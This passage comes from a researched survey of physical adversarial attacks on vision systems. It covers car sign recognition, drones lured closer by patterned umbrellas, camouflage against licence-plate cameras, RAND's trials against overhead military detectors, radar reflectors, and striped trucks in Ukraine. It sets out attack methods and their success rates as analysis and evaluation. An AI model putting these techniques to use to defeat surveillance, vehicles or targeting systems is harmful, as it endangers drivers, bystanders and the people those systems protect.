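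Poor copies of the attacks probably do not explain the failures. None of the original teams had published its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with those teams' advice. The rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7 percent of the time on the original open models, close to or better than the published rates.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by the five possible brands, although they tested one model from each of four brands. A manufacturer may use different cameras and software in different models, so the true share is probably smaller.

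### What sign memory changes

Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory after it disappears. They showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had stood. The three cars treated the sign as present until they had passed its position, whereas ordinary tracking software usually keeps a detection for at most three seconds.

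With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work every time the car could detect the sign. One correct detection is enough for the sign to be remembered and displayed. For a false sign the reverse is true, since the adversary needs only one wrong detection. Suppose the car has m opportunities to store a sign and the attack succeeds at each with probability q. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = q^m

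chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − q)^m

Suppose that an attack to hide a sign and an attack to make a false one appear each succeed in 50 percent of frames (q = 0.5), and that frames are independent. Over five frames, the chance of hiding the sign in all of them is about 3 percent, while the chance of making a false sign appear in at least one is about 97 percent.

Wang and colleagues applied this calculation to outdoor measurements of printed attacks made with full access to each of the open detectors they targeted. They measured the success rate at distances up to 30 metres and assumed ordinary driving speeds.

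| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2's success rate fell so far because it depended on distance. The attack hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres but in only 10 percent of frames at 5 to 10 metres, where the detector had a clear view. The average does not show this difference, and a car that stores its detections needs only that short stretch to detect the sign.

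The formulas treat each opportunity as independent. In practice, a pattern that fools a detector once is probably more likely to fool it again a moment later, in the same light and from almost the same angle. If so, hiding a sign is easier than the formulas imply and making a false one appear is harder, although the direction of the effect stays the same.

The cars' memory of signs can't fully explain why the attacks failed. Six of the 28 failed attacks were on the only car that doesn't remember signs, and the only successful attacks were on a car that does. The patterns probably didn't fool several of these detectors in the first place.

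On the cars, Wang and colleagues tested only attacks that hide real signs, not attacks that create false ones. For SIB, they estimate that false signs would succeed 64.2 percent of the time on other academic models, compared with 12.4 percent for hiding a real one. An earlier study, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), claims that its printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's system in real driving conditions. Making a system misread a sign is closer to creating a false sign than to hiding a real one, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict. None of these tests involved a military target-recognition system, but if one stored detections in the same way, misidentifying a decorated bus once could keep a false "tank" on the operator's screen.

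### An umbrella against tracking drones

Some consumer drones can follow a person automatically. The user marks the person in one frame, and the tracking software draws a box around that person in each later frame. The drone flies forward or back to keep the box the same size. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed umbrellas with patterns that make the software draw too small a box, so the drone flies closer.

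Suppose a drone is 12 metres from a person and the software's box around the person is 100 pixels tall. The person opens the umbrella, and the software draws a box 50 pixels tall around part of the pattern. The drone flies forward until the box is 100 pixels tall again. Everything looks twice as large at half the distance, so if the software keeps following the same part of the pattern, the drone stops at 6 metres. If the software switches to smaller and smaller parts, the drone keeps flying closer.

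Xie and colleagues used expectation over transformation and added a series of simulated pictures at decreasing distances, so that the pattern would keep shrinking the box as the drone approached. They first tested the pattern with full access to four open tracking models, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres. For safety, a person carried the drone instead of flying it, walking towards the umbrella until the box had regained its original size.

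The patterns optimised over decreasing distances brought the drone within half a metre in every run against two of the four models. Patterns made without that step never did so against any of the four. The researchers also report success rates of 100 percent for bringing the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but this is weaker evidence because some runs started inside that range.

They then flew three products whose software they could not inspect, ten times each. An observer walked alongside and estimated the distance from marks on the ground.

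| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 8 of 10 |

The factory setting of the two small drones keeps them close, so they had to approach by only about a metre and a half to reach the crash distance. The larger DJI drone never came that near. Xie and colleagues suspect that it checks the state of its tracking and that the lighter models do not. The samples were also small, so 6 successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. To show the consequences, the researchers separately caught the Mini 4 Pro with a net gun and hit the HoverAir with the umbrella. They also informed the manufacturers.

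Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern, which looks roughly like a standing person, was made without optimising over decreasing distances, the technique behind the best result with full access. In tests on recorded video, patterns of this simpler type had an average transfer score of 13.1 percent, compared with 4.0 percent for those made with the technique.

The human shape raises the question of whether any picture of a person would work. On recorded video, with full access to the models, an ordinary photograph of the tracked person printed on the umbrella scored 36.0 percent, compared with 33.9 percent for the simpler patterns and 53.6 percent for the more elaborate ones. When both the person and the place were new, the photograph scored only 12.6 percent, compared with 34.0 percent for the elaborate patterns. These figures do not show how a photograph would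 have performed against the products. The other umbrellas failed, however, so opening a patterned umbrella was not enough to draw the drones in.

Xie and colleagues also tested defences that look for inconsistencies between successive frames. PercepGuard, which checks whether the bounding box behaves like a pedestrian's, raised an alarm 60.7 percent of the time under the original attack and 2.8 percent after they adapted the pattern to it. The alarm rate of VOGUES, which compares the box with a second detector and with the person's pose, fell less, from 88.8 to 52.4 percent. But VOGUES also raised an alarm 66.3 percent of the time for an ordinary umbrella, so a deployer could not rely on its alarms to recognise an attack in this setting.

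### Clothing and car wraps against surveillance cameras

Reports in 2026 described patterns meant to defeat the cameras of Flock, an American company that records passing vehicles for police forces and local communities. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) describes clothing and car wraps by the cybersecurity researcher Bill Swearingen that can hinder some surveillance algorithms.

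Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, a Czech report on the same project, explains that the camera still takes a normal picture. The pattern is supposed to stop the software from drawing a box around the car, as the 2019 patch did with people. Without a box, the software creates no searchable record of the vehicle.

Swearingen drove a Toyota Yaris with a test pattern past a Flock camera and reported that the system did not detect a vehicle. Centrum.cz notes that this one test on one camera is the only public evidence for the physical effect. Swearingen has not published the raw logs or a complete video, and no independent party has audited the result. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 2.5 percent, by the same calculation as for the drones. A useful measurement would need many passes by the same car with and without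 the pattern, because cameras sometimes miss ordinary cars too.

The project also says it has tested patterns against eleven vision models, and concedes that no single pattern reliably fools all of them. Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns secret so that camera operators cannot retrain their software on them. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking his claims. The project also has a commercial interest, having raised over $40,000 on Kickstarter to sell clothing. The wrapped car was a demonstration and is not for sale, so its result is weak evidence of how well a hooded top would work.

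Blaze News' *This new tech defeats license plate cameras 'ethically and legally'* reports that a patterned licence-plate frame lowers a detector's confidence from 0.84 to 0.00, but the frame's designer, Max Harari, says he has not tried it on an actual Flock camera. The figure therefore applies to whatever detector he used, and the cars tested by Wang and colleagues show that such a result may mean little for a product. Similarly, the reported use of striped trucks in Ukraine does not show that the pattern works.

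### Why prototypes and products give different results

Access to the model explains part of the gap. Athalye and colleagues designed the turtle using the same classifier they tested it on, while the attacks on cars and commercial drones relied on transfer from other models. But transfer worked about half the time between academic models and almost never on the cars, so the products must also differ from the open detectors in other ways. The manufacturers train on their own data, and one car's stop-sign function was much weaker than its speed-limit function.

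How strong an attack appears also depends on what the test counts. The turtle test counts photographs, while the car test counts whole drives past a sign. Counted by photograph, the baseball is a strong result, because the classifier recognised it only 10 percent of the time. But a system that took five independent photographs and needed one correct answer would still recognise it 41 percent of the time.

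The software's response to an error can also help the adversary. When the box is too small, the drones move forward, which brings the pattern closer and makes it easier to see. In the cars, memory makes it harder to hide a sign but would make it easier to get the car to detect one that isn't there. The different results for cars and drones therefore need not mean that drone makers use weaker models.

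Both large product studies come from the same group at the University of California, Irvine, so neither independently confirms the other. Their test conditions were also narrow. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign. This gave the cars about 22 seconds to detect the sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so some of the patterns that failed might hide a sign more often at normal street speeds.

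## Outdoor trials and feasibility studies of military target recognition

Military target recognition systems usually view vehicles from above, and from much farther away than the cars and drones in the product tests. In a 2022 RAND report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined whether adversarial attacks would work under these conditions. They concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies.

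The researchers imagined US forces searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted communications. Analysts have time to view only a small share of the data, so software searches it and people check only what the software reports. Nobody would therefore notice an asset the software missed. The researchers also assumed that the enemy has to alter physical objects or signals, because an intruder inside the US network could do far worse than change pixels.

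### How much the adversary needs to know

The first experiment measured how much an adversary gains from knowing the target model. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 that labelled 73 percent of ordinary pictures correctly. They attacked it digitally with the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack from 2014, assuming five different levels of knowledge about the model.

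| What the adversary knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Weights, training data and design | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing would score 10 percent, so even the least informed adversary made the classifier almost useless. Keeping everything secret preserved only 10 percentage points of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues still advise the Pentagon to protect its model weights and training data, although they describe the adversary's gain from knowing them as minor in this experiment.

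The experiment probably overstates what an uninformed adversary could do in the field. The researchers suggest that CIFAR-10 pictures are so similar that the adversary's substitute model closely resembled the target. When they blurred the adversary's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, the target's accuracy under attack rose from 18 to 20 percent. Real differences in sensors, terrain and vehicles could be much larger, and attacks computed on open detectors mostly failed against commercial cars.

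Two possible defences had serious drawbacks. One was to train several models on separate parts of the data and replace the deployed model if an enemy stole it. With three models, each trained on a third of the data, accuracy under the attack that used the least information was only 10 to 12 percent, because less training data made each model weaker. The other, shuffling the pixels before classification, made attacks much less effective but reduced accuracy on unattacked images by 20 percent.

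### A Jeep filmed from a drone

For the outdoor trial, a photographer filmed a Jeep Wrangler by drone from up to 400 feet (122 metres) as it drove through high desert and dense foliage. The researchers attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They tested three detectors of the same design, trained on satellite images, overhead pictures of cars, and drone footage of a Humvee in a desert. They had full access to all three and used expectation over transformation, which optimises over many simulated views, to make one patch work at different sizes.

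Digital patches reduced detection to nearly zero on all three detectors. The printed patches had a weaker effect that depended on height. In the published examples from about 100 feet (30 metres), the detectors identified the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly that height, the camera could not capture the pattern clearly and the patches stopped working.

Splitting the Jeep into two boxes is much less useful to an enemy than hiding it, since both boxes still show where it is. Zhang and colleagues give no detection rates for the printed patches, so nobody can calculate how much effectiveness the attack lost when the patches were printed. The two tests also used different scenes. The digital patches were placed on images from the detectors' own training collections, while the printed ones were tested in desert, which two of the detectors had not been designed for.

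The detectors also made mistakes without patches. None had a label for "Jeep", and the one trained on satellite images often classified the Jeep as a building. Still, all three located the unaltered Jeep in most frames. The team's technical paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), concluded that overhead attacks are substantially harder to carry out than attacks in previously studied conditions.

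Zhang and colleagues estimate that an enemy would need patches at least the size of football fields. In their example of a realistic mission, an aircraft flies at 25,000 feet and observes from about 250 kilometres away. Going from 100 to 25,000 feet multiplies the distance by 250, so with the same camera, a one-metre patch would have to be 250 metres wide to cover the same number of pixels. But surveillance aircraft carry longer lenses, and with 50 times the focal length, a patch 5 metres wide would be enough.

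The football-field estimate is therefore doubtful, because the number of pixels on the target matters more than the height. A camera that shows a vehicle in enough detail to identify it also shows a large pattern on the roof. The detectors could still locate the Jeep in images where the pattern was too blurred to work. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploiting this by running detectors on enlarged and reduced copies of each image, since a patch is unlikely to work at every size.

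### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argue that hiding a moving vehicle from video is impractical even with a patch that works 99 percent of the time. At 30 frames a second, the patch fails in one frame out of 100 on average:

average time between detections = 1 ÷ (30 × 0.01) = 3.3 seconds

They state in a note that this assumes uncorrelated errors, meaning that a failure in one frame makes a failure in the next no more or less likely. On that assumption, the chance that the detector finds the vehicle at least once in t seconds is

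1 − 0.99^(30t)

For 3.3 seconds the chance is 63 percent, and for 10 seconds it is 95 percent.

As with the road signs, however, successive frames are not independent, because a car at 50 km/h moves less than half a metre between them. If the patch instead works or fails for a whole second at a time, and still works in 99 percent of frames, the average wait for a detection rises to about 100 seconds.

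| Length of video | Chance of a detection if frames are independent | Chance if each result lasts one second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 26% | 1% |
| 10 seconds | 95% | 10% |
| 60 seconds | nearly 100% | 45% |

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a drone to film cars with adversarial patches on their roofs. On average over the footage, a white car in the sun kept 75 percent of its usual detection score, while a blue car in the shade kept only 21 percent. A patch that suits the car and the light may therefore keep working for a long stretch of video.

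A single detection is also not enough to follow a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues expect a clever algorithm to build an accurate track from one detection every 3.3 seconds, but some tracking software drops an object after three seconds without a detection. Even if frames were independent, about 40 percent of the gaps would be longer than that. However, a 99 percent success rate is a generous assumption for a printed patch. At 90 percent, with independent frames, the detector would find the vehicle about three times a second.

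### Other trials from the air

Du and colleagues had already tested full-size cars from heights above 100 feet, filming from a tenth-floor balcony at 40 metres (131 feet) and from a drone at 60 metres (197 feet). They put paper patches measuring 1.19 by 0.84 metres on the cars' roofs. In some runs they instead laid three patterned strips on the ground around the car, so that a driver could park inside the pattern without altering the vehicle.

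The researchers had full access to the target, a YOLOv3 detector, and measured its objectness score, its confidence that a box contains an object. Cars with roof patches kept 20 to 34 percent of their usual score in the balcony film and 21 to 75 percent in the drone film. The strips worked better than roof patches in digital tests on the street scene but were less effective outdoors, where cars kept 43 to 75 percent of their score.

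Du and colleagues' patches reduced the scores at nearly twice the height at which RAND's stopped working. But the team had optimised them on pictures of the same places, taken from the same heights, while RAND's had to work as a drone changed height over varied terrain. Du and colleagues also did not film cars with unoptimised paper patches for comparison. In their digital tests, random patterns alone lowered the scores by 22 to 51 percent, so some of the outdoor effect may come from covering part of the roof.

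Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, also placed patterns around the target instead of on it. They report strong physical attacks that transfer between aerial detectors.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (June 2026) repeated the digital part of this research with another YOLOv3 detector. They measured its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well a detector finds and correctly labels objects. On the street scene filmed from 40 metres, roof patches reduced the score from 56 to 6. Random patterns reduced it to 20, so covering the roof accounted for much of the drop.

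The paper's physical results repeat those of Du and colleagues. The table that presents them cites that study and contains the same values, and the video frame counts also match, at 5,225 for the street and 2,126 for the car park. The paper therefore adds a digital experiment, but not a second outdoor trial that confirms the first.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (September 2026) are more sceptical in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They simulated a city and viewed its vehicles from heights of 19 to 63 metres. They printed and scanned 216 colour samples to find which colours their printer could reproduce, then optimised a two-metre decal using only those colours. For comparison, they put an ordinary decal of the same size on the same vehicles.

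The optimised decal hid at most 1.8 percentage points more vehicles than the ordinary one against any of the four detectors. A version limited to generic, evenly spaced colours, instead of those the printer could reproduce, hid up to 2.6 points more. The researchers had full access to one of the four detectors, RetinaNet, so lack of knowledge about the detector does not explain the weak result there. Many earlier papers report no such comparison, and Shrestha and colleagues warn that the success rates in those papers may mostly reflect having an extra object on the vehicle.

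The decal worked much better against some segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. One of them, DeepLabv3, missed 77 percent of the vehicles with the optimised decal and 17 percent of those with the ordinary one. Seen from almost directly overhead, the decal succeeded against another, SegFormer-B0, 69 percent of the time from a height of 19 to 30 metres and 4 percent of the time from 50 to 63 metres.

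Part of the weakness comes from using one pattern for every vehicle and viewpoint. On 24 simulated images, the general decal fooled SegFormer-B0 42 percent of the time, while decals computed for each image always succeeded. An enemy can't reprint a decal for each frame of a drone's video, so the results for image-specific decals are a poor predictor of success in the field.

The physical test used two die-cast model vehicles, photographed from distances scaled to match the simulated heights. None of the 21 photographs within the simulated range hid the vehicle. With no successes in 21 attempts, the 95 percent upper limit on the true success rate is

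1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 13.3 percent

The corresponding rate in simulation was 12.1 percent, so the test was too small to show whether printing weakened the attack. Shrestha and colleagues make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

| Trial | Height | Target model | Digital or simulated result | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 122 m | Three Faster R-CNN detectors | Detection fell to nearly zero | Jeep split into two objects at about 30 m, no effect higher up |
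| Du and colleagues | 40 and 60 m | YOLOv3 | Roof patches lowered scores by 71 to 88% | Roof patches lowered scores by 25 to 80% |
| Woo and Lee | 40 m | YOLOv3 | Precision fell from 56 to 6 | No new measurements |
| Shrestha and colleagues | 19 to 63 m | Four detectors | At most 2.6 points above the ordinary decal | 0 of 21 on die-cast models |

These trials support RAND's view that digital tests overstate the danger from printed patches, and the simulations support its finding that patches weaken with height. The results do not support 100 feet as a general limit, because the patches of Du and colleagues still lowered scores at 197 feet. The limit depends on the camera, the patch and the range of views in which the patch has to work. None of the trials used an operational military system, and the detectors in such systems may be stronger or weaker than those tested.

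### Radar reflectors

Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks on synthetic aperture radar, in which a moving sensor sends out radio pulses and an image is built from their echoes. It works at night and through vegetation. A printed pattern does not work against it, so the adversary has to change the radio signal that returns to the sensor. One cheap way to do this is with a corner reflector, which has three reflective surfaces that send pulses back towards their source. A reflector one foot wide can look as bright as an object of 500 square metres.

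The researchers ran this test entirely in simulation. They trained a RetinaNet detector on radar images of ten types of military vehicle pasted into larger landscapes, then added the computed reflection of a one-foot reflector.

| Test | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
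| The same reflectors, after retraining the detector | 56% |

Retraining the detector almost removed the effect, but only for the reflector used in the retraining. An enemy could switch to larger reflectors or use several at once, and Zhang and colleagues expect that enough of them could hide a scene completely. They still consider the tactic poor, because bright spots on radar usually indicate something man-made and may lead the other side to send a camera for a closer look.

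An enemy could also transmit false radar signals, which can fool people as well as software. The enemy would have to track the radar accurately, and the method exploits how radar works rather than a weakness of neural networks.

### Deceiving two sensors at once

Sensor fusion combines the output of several sensors into one estimate of what is present. A patch that fools a camera leaves the vehicle's radar reflection unchanged, and a corner reflector does not hide the vehicle from a camera. To defeat both sensors, an enemy needs two deceptions that work on the same vehicle at the same time. If each works half the time, independently of the other, both work a quarter of the time.

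The number of sensors an enemy has to deceive also depends on how the system combines them. In a system with three sensors, a rule that makes it harder to hide a real target can make it easier to create a false one:

| The system reports a target when | Sensors to deceive to hide a target | Sensors to deceive to create a false target |
|---|---|---|
| Any sensor detects it | 3 | 1 |
| At least two detect it | 2 | 2 |
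| All three detect it | 1 | 3 |

Zhang and colleagues expect sensor fusion to defeat most adversarial attacks, but they did not test a fused system. Their main example is a fusion failure that involved no adversary. In 2018 an Uber test car with a camera, radar and a laser scanner killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its label for her at least six times and discarded the record of her movement each time. The researchers recommend that fusion software keep an object's history when its label changes. They consider a simple majority vote too crude because several sensors can fail at once.

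The enemy may also have simpler options that don't require knowledge of the model. In a test of software that recognises speakers in intercepted audio, a sophisticated adversarial attack reduced accuracy from 82 to 70 percent, while slightly lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32 percent. Parking a vehicle behind a larger object can hide it from radar, although the enemy has to guess where the radar will be.

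### False targets and red teams

Zhang and colleagues did not study decoys or other attacks that create false positives, because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. Their reassuring conclusion therefore does not cover a pattern that makes a bus look like a tank. Their arithmetic on video even suggests that such a pattern would have an advantage. If it produced the label "tank" in only 1 percent of frames, and frames were independent, a false tank would appear every 3.3 seconds on average. Good tracking software could discard isolated errors, and the human reviewers in RAND's scenario would see false positives because they check every reported target.

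Once analysts discover an adversarial pattern, retraining against that example is often easy. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and that a software update can then reach the field in hours. They could not estimate how long discovery would take, because it depends on luck and on how often people check the system. Attacks that hide objects are especially hard to discover, since the software reports nothing unusual.

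They therefore recommend that the Pentagon reproduce published attacks in simulation or outdoors before relying on its models. They had failed to reproduce some of these attacks and suspected that researchers had published only their best examples. DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a red team for this kind of testing, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses.

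## Reports from use in Ukraine and in civilian incidents

In the spring of 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks with bold black and white stripes spread on Russian and Ukrainian Telegram channels. Commentators thought the stripes were meant to confuse the software in Ukrainian drones. Reports from the war are the closest thing to evidence from real use, because none of the outdoor trials involved an operational military system. The reports show that the disguise exists, but neither side has published figures on whether it works.

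### Striped trucks and the drones that hunt them

Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* describes Ural and KAMAZ trucks with stripes painted across their body panels, wheels and tyres. Ukraine was then attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian report that draws on The Telegraph, says such strikes quadrupled between February and May. Russia therefore had reason to try a cheap disguise without knowing whether it worked, so its use of the paint is weak evidence that the paint works.

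The most often mentioned drone is the Hornet, which is American-made, built of polystyrene and reported to cost about $4,600 or $6,000. It reportedly has a "choose-and-forget" mode, in which software may flag an object, an operator selects it, and the drone flies into it without further steering. Some experts believe the Hornet can also find and strike targets by itself. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike.

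The operator's role matters because the stripes do not fool people. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, quoted by Vesti.bg, expects the paint to have little effect on an operator, who may not even notice it through a thermal camera. The defence news site The War Zone, cited by Business Standard, says such conspicuous trucks may be easier for people to spot.

Suppose the software flags 60 percent of plain trucks and 45 percent of striped ones. If operators look only at what it flags, the stripes help the drivers. But if operators also watch the rest of the video, and notice 20 percent of the unflagged plain trucks and 60 percent of the unflagged striped ones, they find 68 percent of all plain trucks and 78 percent of all striped ones. The stripes then leave the drivers worse off. In July 2026 The Economist reported, in an article that Infobae published in Spanish, that human pilots still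 flew most combat drones. It expected software to take over more of the work as the number of drones grows.

Measuring the effect would take many recorded encounters. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of plain and striped trucks that the software recognises, an analyst who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

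encounters with each kind of truck. For 60 and 45 percent, n is about 170. The monitoring group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, but a list of strikes leaves out every truck that a drone flew past, so nobody can calculate a recognition rate from it.

### Unfamiliar paint and computed patterns

According to RFE/RL, forest-green paint and the "Z" on Russian vehicles would be obvious cues for a recognition model. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told the broadcaster that patterns missing from a drone's database would certainly affect its detector. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said that stripes push a truck "out of distribution", meaning it no longer resembles the model's training images.

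Someone painting stripes on a truck doesn't need the target model, a substitute for it or queries to it, unlike someone computing an adversarial pattern. Because the stripes aren't designed for a particular model, they can affect several at once if none was trained on images of striped trucks, whereas computed patterns often fail on models they were not made for. But the painter can't choose which wrong label a model gives, or know in advance whether it will give one. The stripes barely change the truck's size, outline or shadow, so a model that relies on those may still recognise it.

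Ukrainian analysts cited in UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* think the stripes make practically no sense against machine vision. They point out that navies painted similar patterns on ships in the First World War to mislead people using optical rangefinders, and that algorithms work on different principles. This is a good reason not to expect the old effect, but it does not rule out the effect Humphreys describes. In digital tests by Du and colleagues, even random patterns on car roofs lowered the scores of a detector not made for military use, so a pattern can weaken detection without being computed for that purpose.

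A developer could make the model less strict about what counts as a military truck so that it accepts more unusual ones as targets, but it may then accept more civilian trucks too. Civilian and military vehicles share the roads where the Hornets look for targets. De Cubber noted that a model that learns to recognise military buses should not extend the label to school buses.

### Tyres on parked bombers

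A satellite picture from 28 August 2023 shows a Russian Tu-95 bomber at the Engels-2 air base with car or truck tyres on its wings and fuselage. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* said the tyres' effectiveness was unknown, but suggested that they might break up the aircraft's infrared signature and so confuse cruise missiles that match images from their seekers against stored pictures. Ukraine had received the British Storm Shadow and the French SCALP-EG, which have infrared imaging seekers. Other observers thought the tyres might give some physical protection against drones.

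Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a think-tank event in Washington in September 2024 that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above once there are tyres on its wings. She called tyres a "classic unclassified example", according to the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024). The headline of The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented her remark as US military confirmation of Russia's purpose, but she named neither Russia nor any missile, and she cited no test. Her job gives weight to the claim that tyres make planes harder for some models to recognise, but her remark doesn't show that tyres saved an aircraft.

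Russia has also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, probably to make missiles hit empty concrete. The silhouettes are meant to cause false positives, unlike the tyres and stripes, which are meant to cause false negatives.

The reports vary in quality from one claim to the next:

| Claim | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Some Russian trucks have stripes | Photographs from both sides' Telegram channels | Good, but the number of trucks is unknown |
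| The stripes are meant to fool software | Inference by outside experts | Plausible |
| The stripes reduce recognition | Reasoning about how models learn, which other analysts dispute | Untested in public |
| Ukraine adapts faster than Russia | Statement by Brave1 in Infobae | Unverified, from an interested party |
| Russia put tyres on bombers | Commercial satellite pictures | Good |
| Tyres confuse vision models | Remark by a senior US official in CSIS | Credible, but without data |

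### How long a disguise lasts

Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, because people will notice it immediately and developers will retrain the model on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles. The other side will then change the paint. RFE/RL reported a truck with a swirling black-and-white pattern soon after the first stripes. This may be an early sign of that cycle, or a different painter may have done it. Brave1's spokesperson said Russia was continuously testing new camouflage and Ukraine was continuously adapting, but declined to discuss specifics.

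How much protection the paint gives depends on how quickly each side reacts. If a new scheme works for r days before a retrained model reaches the drones, and the enemy then takes p days to notice and repaint, the disguise works for a share of the time equal to

r ÷ (r + p)

Moore described a case in which retraining takes six months and the enemy puts something else on the wings the next day. The disguise then works more than 99 percent of the time. If retraining takes a week and repainting a month, it works 19 percent of the time. Gregory Allen, who chaired the CSIS event, cited a colleague's view that Russian tactics change weekly and that models have to keep up. Moore wanted users in the field to label new pictures and retrain models themselves, and Central Command had chosen five suppliers for a trial of this approach the following month.

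A disguise also stops working sooner the more widely an army uses it, because every painted truck that a drone films can become a training picture. A model may take much longer to learn to recognize a few decorated vehicles than a whole striped fleet. Retraining can counter computed patterns too, but an inconspicuous one might go unnoticed for months, while anyone who watches the video can see stripes.

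### How often recognition fails without deception

Paint, if it has any effect, adds to an error rate that is already high. The best-known figures are for Maven, the Pentagon project that has used computer vision since 2017 to find objects in drone and satellite imagery. A 2026 Military Times report, prompted by the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, puts Maven's accuracy at roughly 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy falls below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they are at least two years old.

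| System and conditions | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Maven, early use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Maven in the Philippines, after desert training | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Maven in Ukraine, before retraining | 10 to 30% | The Wire China |
| Experimental US Air Force model, 2021 | About 25% | Military Times |
| Maven overall, published 2024 | About 60% | Military Times |
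| Maven in adverse conditions, published 2024 | Below 30% | Military Times |

The first row comes from *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven. Manson gave the next two figures in an interview with The Wire China. The rows do not all measure the same thing. A share of wrong detections counts false alarms, while a share of objects identified may count only misses, so labeling a bus as a tank would affect the two differently. Manson also found that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms because it had no baseline for human performance. The 84 percent figure came later, and Military Times gives no human figure for bad weather, which also makes it harder for people to see.

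In Ukraine, Maven made errors like those the stripes are meant to cause. Its algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or tell intact tanks from tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Accuracy recovered after the military collected new satellite pictures and the suppliers retrained the models, though this took time. Nobody had tried to deceive the software in these cases, whereas an enemy using paint could change the pattern after the model had learned it.

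The Air Force model had a confidence of 90 percent but was right about a quarter of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson attributed this to training on the wrong data. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. His statement is more believable because a manufacturer has little reason to understate its product's performance, but he gave no count.

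Maven has probably improved since 2024. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) reports dramatic progress in the Maven Smart System, the platform staff use to plan strikes. CSIS gives no accuracy figure for the recognition models, which are separate and feed detections into the platform. Analysts are supposed to check each label, but it is uncertain how carefully they do so. Kraus recounts an officer who described approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession with the word "Accept".

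Image classifiers make so many ordinary errors that it is hard to tell what caused any single one. If software recognises 60 percent of plain trucks and 45 percent of striped ones, as supposed earlier, it misses 55 of every 100 striped trucks. If the paint never helps the software recognise a truck, it would have missed 40 of those 55 without the paint. An investigator who blamed the stripes for every miss would be wrong almost three times out of four. Outsiders can't replace these supposed rates with real ones. Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, and Brave1 would have reason to claim success whether or not the paint worked.

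### Fake video and crafted patterns

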